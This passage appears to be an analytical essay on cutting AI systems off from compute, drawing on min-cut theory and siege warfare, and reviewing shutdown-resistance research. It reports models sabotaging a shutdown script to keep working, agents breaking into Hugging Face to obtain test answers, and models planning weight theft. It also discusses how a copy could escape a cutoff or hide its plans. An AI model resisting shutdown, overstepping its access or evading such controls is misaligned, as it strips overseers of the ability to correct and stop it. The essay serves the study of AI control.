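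They represented each railway district as a point and the tracks between neighbouring districts as a link with a daily capacity. A cut in such a network is a set of links whose removal leaves no route from the source to the destination. Its capacity is the sum of its links' capacities, and the minimum cut is the one with the smallest capacity.

All traffic has to cross every cut somewhere, so the network can never carry more than the capacity of its minimum cut. L. R. Ford and D. R. Fulkerson, also at RAND, proved in *Maximal flow through a network* that the greatest possible flow always equals that capacity.

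The railway model had 44 points and 105 links. Harris and Ross found a way to send 163,000 tons a day from the Soviet Union to its satellites. They also found a cut, a line across the map, where the links could carry 163,000 tons a day in total. Since the two numbers matched, no larger flow and no smaller cut could exist. Schrijver had the Pentagon declassify the study in 1999. In *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (2012), he points out that Harris and Ross wanted the cut, which they labelled "the bottleneck", because it showed the air force where to attack. Mathematicians had come to know the problem as one of moving as much freight as possible.

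The maximum flow used only about 58% of the railway capacity inside western Russia, so bombers could have destroyed a lot of track there without reducing what reached eastern Europe.

Harris and Ross acknowledged limits to their method. Traffic can be rerouted even after an attacker cuts every through line, though planners tended to see a railway as a set of separate through lines. In one example, two towns have a direct line that carries 30 trains a day and a detour that carries 10. If the direct line were cut, Harris and Ross thought the railway might still get 15 to 18 trains through, rather than 10, because the stations at each end could handle more. They also warned that the calculation could be no more accurate than the attacker's intelligence.

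They also had not yet found a realistic way to include storage. The minimum cut describes steady traffic, so an attacker can't use it to work out how long a full depot will last. This limitation matters a great deal for chips, because customers keep the accelerators they already have when supply is cut at the factories.

A planner could also label each link with the harm that cutting it would cause, instead of its capacity, and use the same mathematics to find the least harmful set of links to cut. For example, disabling one group of servers and two accounts might separate a system from its compute as completely as blacking out a city would.

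### What is left after cutting 95%

Suppose that an AI system draws on four sources, with 800, 400, 200 and 50 accelerators, and that one copy needs 16. The total is 1,450, enough for 90 copies. Cutting 95% of it leaves

1,450 × 0.05 = 72.5,

or about 72 accelerators, which is still enough for four copies.

An army that received 5% of its rations would collapse as a whole, whereas the AI system loses 86 of its 90 copies and each of the remaining four is as capable as before. The cut achieves a lot if the danger comes from many copies working together, as in the intelligence recursion that worries proponents of MAIM, but much less if one copy is enough to steal more computing power and start again.

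The location of the remaining accelerators also matters. An authority that shut down the three largest sites would remove 96.6% of the total, but the 50 accelerators at the last site could run three copies. If it instead left 15 accelerators at each of the four sites, it would remove 95.9%, and no site could run a copy by itself. But the later four-bit version of K2 runs on eight accelerators, so each site could still run a copy of that version.

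If the system's only program runs on a single server and reaches all four sources through one connection, that connection is a bottleneck, and cutting it is enough to cut off all four. But if every site has its own weights and program, the sites share no link, and the authority has to deal with all four. Soviet freight had to cross the bottleneck because it was needed in eastern Europe, whereas a model can run wherever accelerators are available, so it may not need to bring anything across.

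### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who controlled the chokepoint | How soon the cut worked | What survived or filled the gap | Getting back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | OpenAI | Hours for the first runs, ten days for the last copy found | Weights that OpenAI kept | OpenAI can restart the model |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, on the government's orders | Hours | Weights, chips and staff | 19 days |
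| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Microsoft | Seven weeks after the first news report | Recordings, probably moved elsewhere | Microsoft could restore the services |
| US limits on chip sales to China | US government and chip makers | Years | Chips already in China, smuggling, Huawei | Sales could resume, but Huawei has grown |
| Iranian strikes on Amazon | Nobody on Iran's side | At once | Customers' copies in other regions | Incomplete after nearly eight months |
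| Emotet takedown | Police, once they had the servers | January to April 2021 | Source code | Criminals rebuilt it that November |
| Iran's internet shutdowns | Iranian state | Within hours | Domestic network, smuggled satellite terminals | Traffic recovered only partly |
| Filtering dangerous training data | Developer | Only in the next model | Public data, and fine-tuning for under $100 | Restoring the data restores the knowledge |

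Software is much more vulnerable than an army to an interrupted supply, because a server stops as soon as it loses power, whatever the model does, while hungry soldiers can fight for days. The slow cuts in the table were usually slow because people took time to notice or decide, or because the target already had a stock of the withheld resource.

Reserves differ enormously. A data centre with enough diesel for one day is worse prepared than most besieged towns were. A company with a warehouse of accelerators can go without new ones for years, though it falls behind its competitors. Weights in storage need no supplies, so a checkpoint is unchanged after a year on a disk, whereas a garrison without food would starve in that time.

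An AI model can be copied, and nothing in siege warfare corresponds to that. One soldier's escape from a surrounded town doesn't save the army inside, but a single copy of a model that escapes and finds enough hardware may be able to rebuild everything the attackers destroyed, as criminals rebuilt Emotet from its source code.

Compute and data are also easier to replace than food, for which soldiers have no substitute. A customer that loses one cloud company can try another, and a developer short of human text can generate some of its own.

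Lorries and trains carrying supplies have to follow roads and rails that a pilot can see. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts is just as conspicuous, which is why plans for inspections and sabotage concentrate on large training sites. But a single copy of an AI system inside such a building is almost invisible from outside, so an attacker may know exactly where the data centre is without knowing what is running in it.

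Who owns the chokepoint probably explains more of the table than any other factor. An army usually has to fight for the road it wants to close, whereas in many of the AI cases the party that could stop the system already owned or supplied it. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours because the government could enforce it in an American court. The comparison with war fits best where whoever wants to stop the system lacks such power over it, as with Iran's drones or an AI that nobody controls. Cutting off supply is also slowest, most destructive or least certain in those cases.

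Sieges starve civilians as well as soldiers. Cutting off an AI system can also harm bystanders, sometimes far away, because these systems share buildings, power lines and networks with banks and hospitals. The harm depends mainly on how precisely the cutoff is targeted. It could range from one customer, if a provider revokes an account, to whole countries under Vermeer's options.

A siege is also hard to undo, while a model can restart within minutes of getting its power back. It is therefore reasonable to cut off a research run early, on weak evidence, if a false alarm would lose only a few hours' work. A bombed data centre can't be restarted so quickly, and some of Amazon's customers have lost their data for good. The ease of restarting a model also makes other copies a concern, because whoever holds one could run it elsewhere.

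### Opponents who expect to be cut off

People who expect an attack on their supplies prepare for it. When UN air forces tried a second Operation Strangle in Korea in 1951, the North Koreans moved anti-aircraft guns to the important targets. By December they could repair a cut railway line in under six hours and a bridge in two to four days. Unit 8200 seems to have moved its recordings within days of a newspaper report about them, and the UAE is considering putting data centres underground.

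Some countries prepare for economic warfare by striking first. Harrison and Voth describe Britain and Germany each trying to pre-empt the other's efforts to cut off its supplies. *Desperate Measures* (2020) examines how economic isolation can push a country at war towards risky strategies, mainly using the example of Germany in both world wars. In February 1917, under a British blockade, Germany resumed sinking merchant ships without warning. The United States declared war on Germany two months later. Harrison warns that the threat of economic warfare is powerful but doesn't always work as hoped.

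States competing over AI might react similarly. A government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has reason to hoard them and to support its own industry, as China has done. It might also rush to finish a dangerous project while it still can. Sun Tzu's point about desperate soldiers applies here, and is a reason not to threaten a rival's data centres without offering an acceptable alternative.

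No AI system is publicly known to have copied itself to another country because it expected somebody to switch it off. To do so, the system would have to move a large file past any limits its owner had set, then find 16 accelerators and keep paying for them. People could notice at each step. A system that waited until the cutoff began might have only minutes to do this.

Surprise makes a cutoff more effective, but deterrence requires the other side to know about it in advance. MAIM's proponents want governments to publish their escalation ladder. Gruetzemacher hopes that visible preparations would deter even a hostile AI by making it less sure that a takeover would succeed. This may work on a system that weighs its chances carefully, but one that expected to be shut down anyway would have less to lose by trying.

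Gruetzemacher's better suggestion is to rely on physical and mathematical limits that hold even when the opponent knows about them. His examples include cryptographic authorisation in the hardware of autonomous machines, and power stations that people can shut down quickly by hand. A signed chip licence also holds when the opponent knows about it.

### Would anyone pull the plug?

*Can we just pull the plug?*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives reasons to doubt that anyone would shut down a dangerous AI system in time. The most powerful models run in the data centres of companies that earn money from them and don't like to turn them off. When developers saw models planning to steal their own weights, it argues, they found reasons to dismiss each incident, saying either that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that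 the test was too contrived to count.

The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI let a suspicious run continue in June, and after the break-in at Hugging Face it delayed research but kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, whose commercial version has extra safeguards. Anthropic gave up the revenue from two models within hours of a written government order. A company may therefore find it easier to switch off a product when a government orders it to than when its own staff are worried.

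The technical argument is that an AI smarter than people would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time anyone noticed, it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, as smaller copies on stolen computers, or on machines that people would refuse to switch off.

Even without escaping, an AI that runs a country's payments or hospital records is protected from being cut off, because the cutoff would harm the public. A garrison in a town full of civilians is safer from bombardment for a similar reason. The AI could end up in this position through ordinary commercial success, without planning it.

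The rest of the argument depends on abilities that no known system has shown. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left clues that led investigators to them. A more capable system might well avoid such mistakes. The argument also mostly assumes that such a system would try.

### Thorstad's doubts about shutdown resistance

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) examines that answer in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. He asks whether it is difficult to design competent agents that will shut down on request when their actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. He concludes that the usual arguments for the difficulty need further assumptions and more evidence, though he doesn't claim to show that the task is easy.

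According to a familiar argument, agents will tend to preserve themselves because they can achieve almost any goal better if they still exist. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on might help with one but conflict with another. A catastrophe would also prevent an agent from achieving most goals, so an agent would need unusual priorities to resist shutdown if doing so caused one.

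He then turns to the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues that Perez also cites. The models had a list of maths problems to solve, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers asked the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when they told it that shutting down took priority over any other instruction.

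Thorstad adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down. Telling the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system worked just as well. Sun Tzu's desperate soldiers would be very unlikely to stop resisting under a similar threat.

His reading of the results is mostly fair. The maths problems were a single task on which nothing harmful depended, and one model accounted for most of the persistent resistance. But most models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is less comforting, and a safety measure that depends on finding the right wording is weak. All three of those models also date from 2025, so the results may not apply well to agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

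Thorstad also examines two mathematical arguments. In one, Elliott Thornley imagines an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Using six assumptions about how the agent chooses, he proves that the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome it expects from staying on.

Thorstad objects that nobody in this model has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will also see a difference between staying on and staying on after being told to stop.

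This is a good reply for an agent that means well and has made a mistake. It is less reassuring about one that has been hiding what it does, since that agent may learn from the request only that somebody has noticed. Even if most agents care about human wishes, the ones about to cause a catastrophe are unlikely to be typical. Thorstad could answer that a well-meaning agent can also cause a catastrophe by accident, and nobody knows how common each kind would be.

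In the second mathematical argument, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider what an agent does in situations it never met in training. Many different reward functions, or rules for scoring outcomes, would have produced the same behaviour during training, and they assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of them. Take a rule under which the agent would choose to shut down. Swapping the score for being off with the score for some state the agent can keep returning to gives a rule under which it would carry on, provided that it cares enough about the future. If there are n such states, the chance that the agent shuts down is therefore at most about

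1 ÷ (n + 1),

or one in ten when there are nine.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all the rules are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He is right that models generalise from what they learn, and the calculation is much less convincing without the assumption. Still, OpenAI's agents had presumably also learned that breaking into companies is wrong, and they did it anyway to get the answers to a test.

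All of this concerns agents that receive a request. Cutting the power doesn't require the agent to comply, so it works equally well on obedient and defiant agents, as long as it reaches every copy. Thorstad's doubts matter here mainly because a defiant agent might have made copies beforehand. If such agents are rare, most emergencies will involve machines the owner can find, and a well-prepared cut will usually be enough. The commercial objection would remain, because even a perfectly obedient model stops only if somebody is willing to give the order.

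Thorstad's other concern is that training agents to accept shutdown can make them perform worse. He discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to be indifferent to how long they keep running. In his example, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two moves, and it can press a button to extend the game to five. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins. The indifferent agent in effect chooses between the short and long games at random, with equal odds, however many coins it gives up by stopping early. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax, and notes that Cullen and colleagues know about it.

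Cutting off a model from outside avoids this penalty, because the developer doesn't have to limit the model's tendency to continue. But it requires separate circuits, restricted links and backup suppliers, and it interrupts service to customers. Some of these burdens fall on people who never chose to use the model, so a developer comparing the two approaches may underestimate them.
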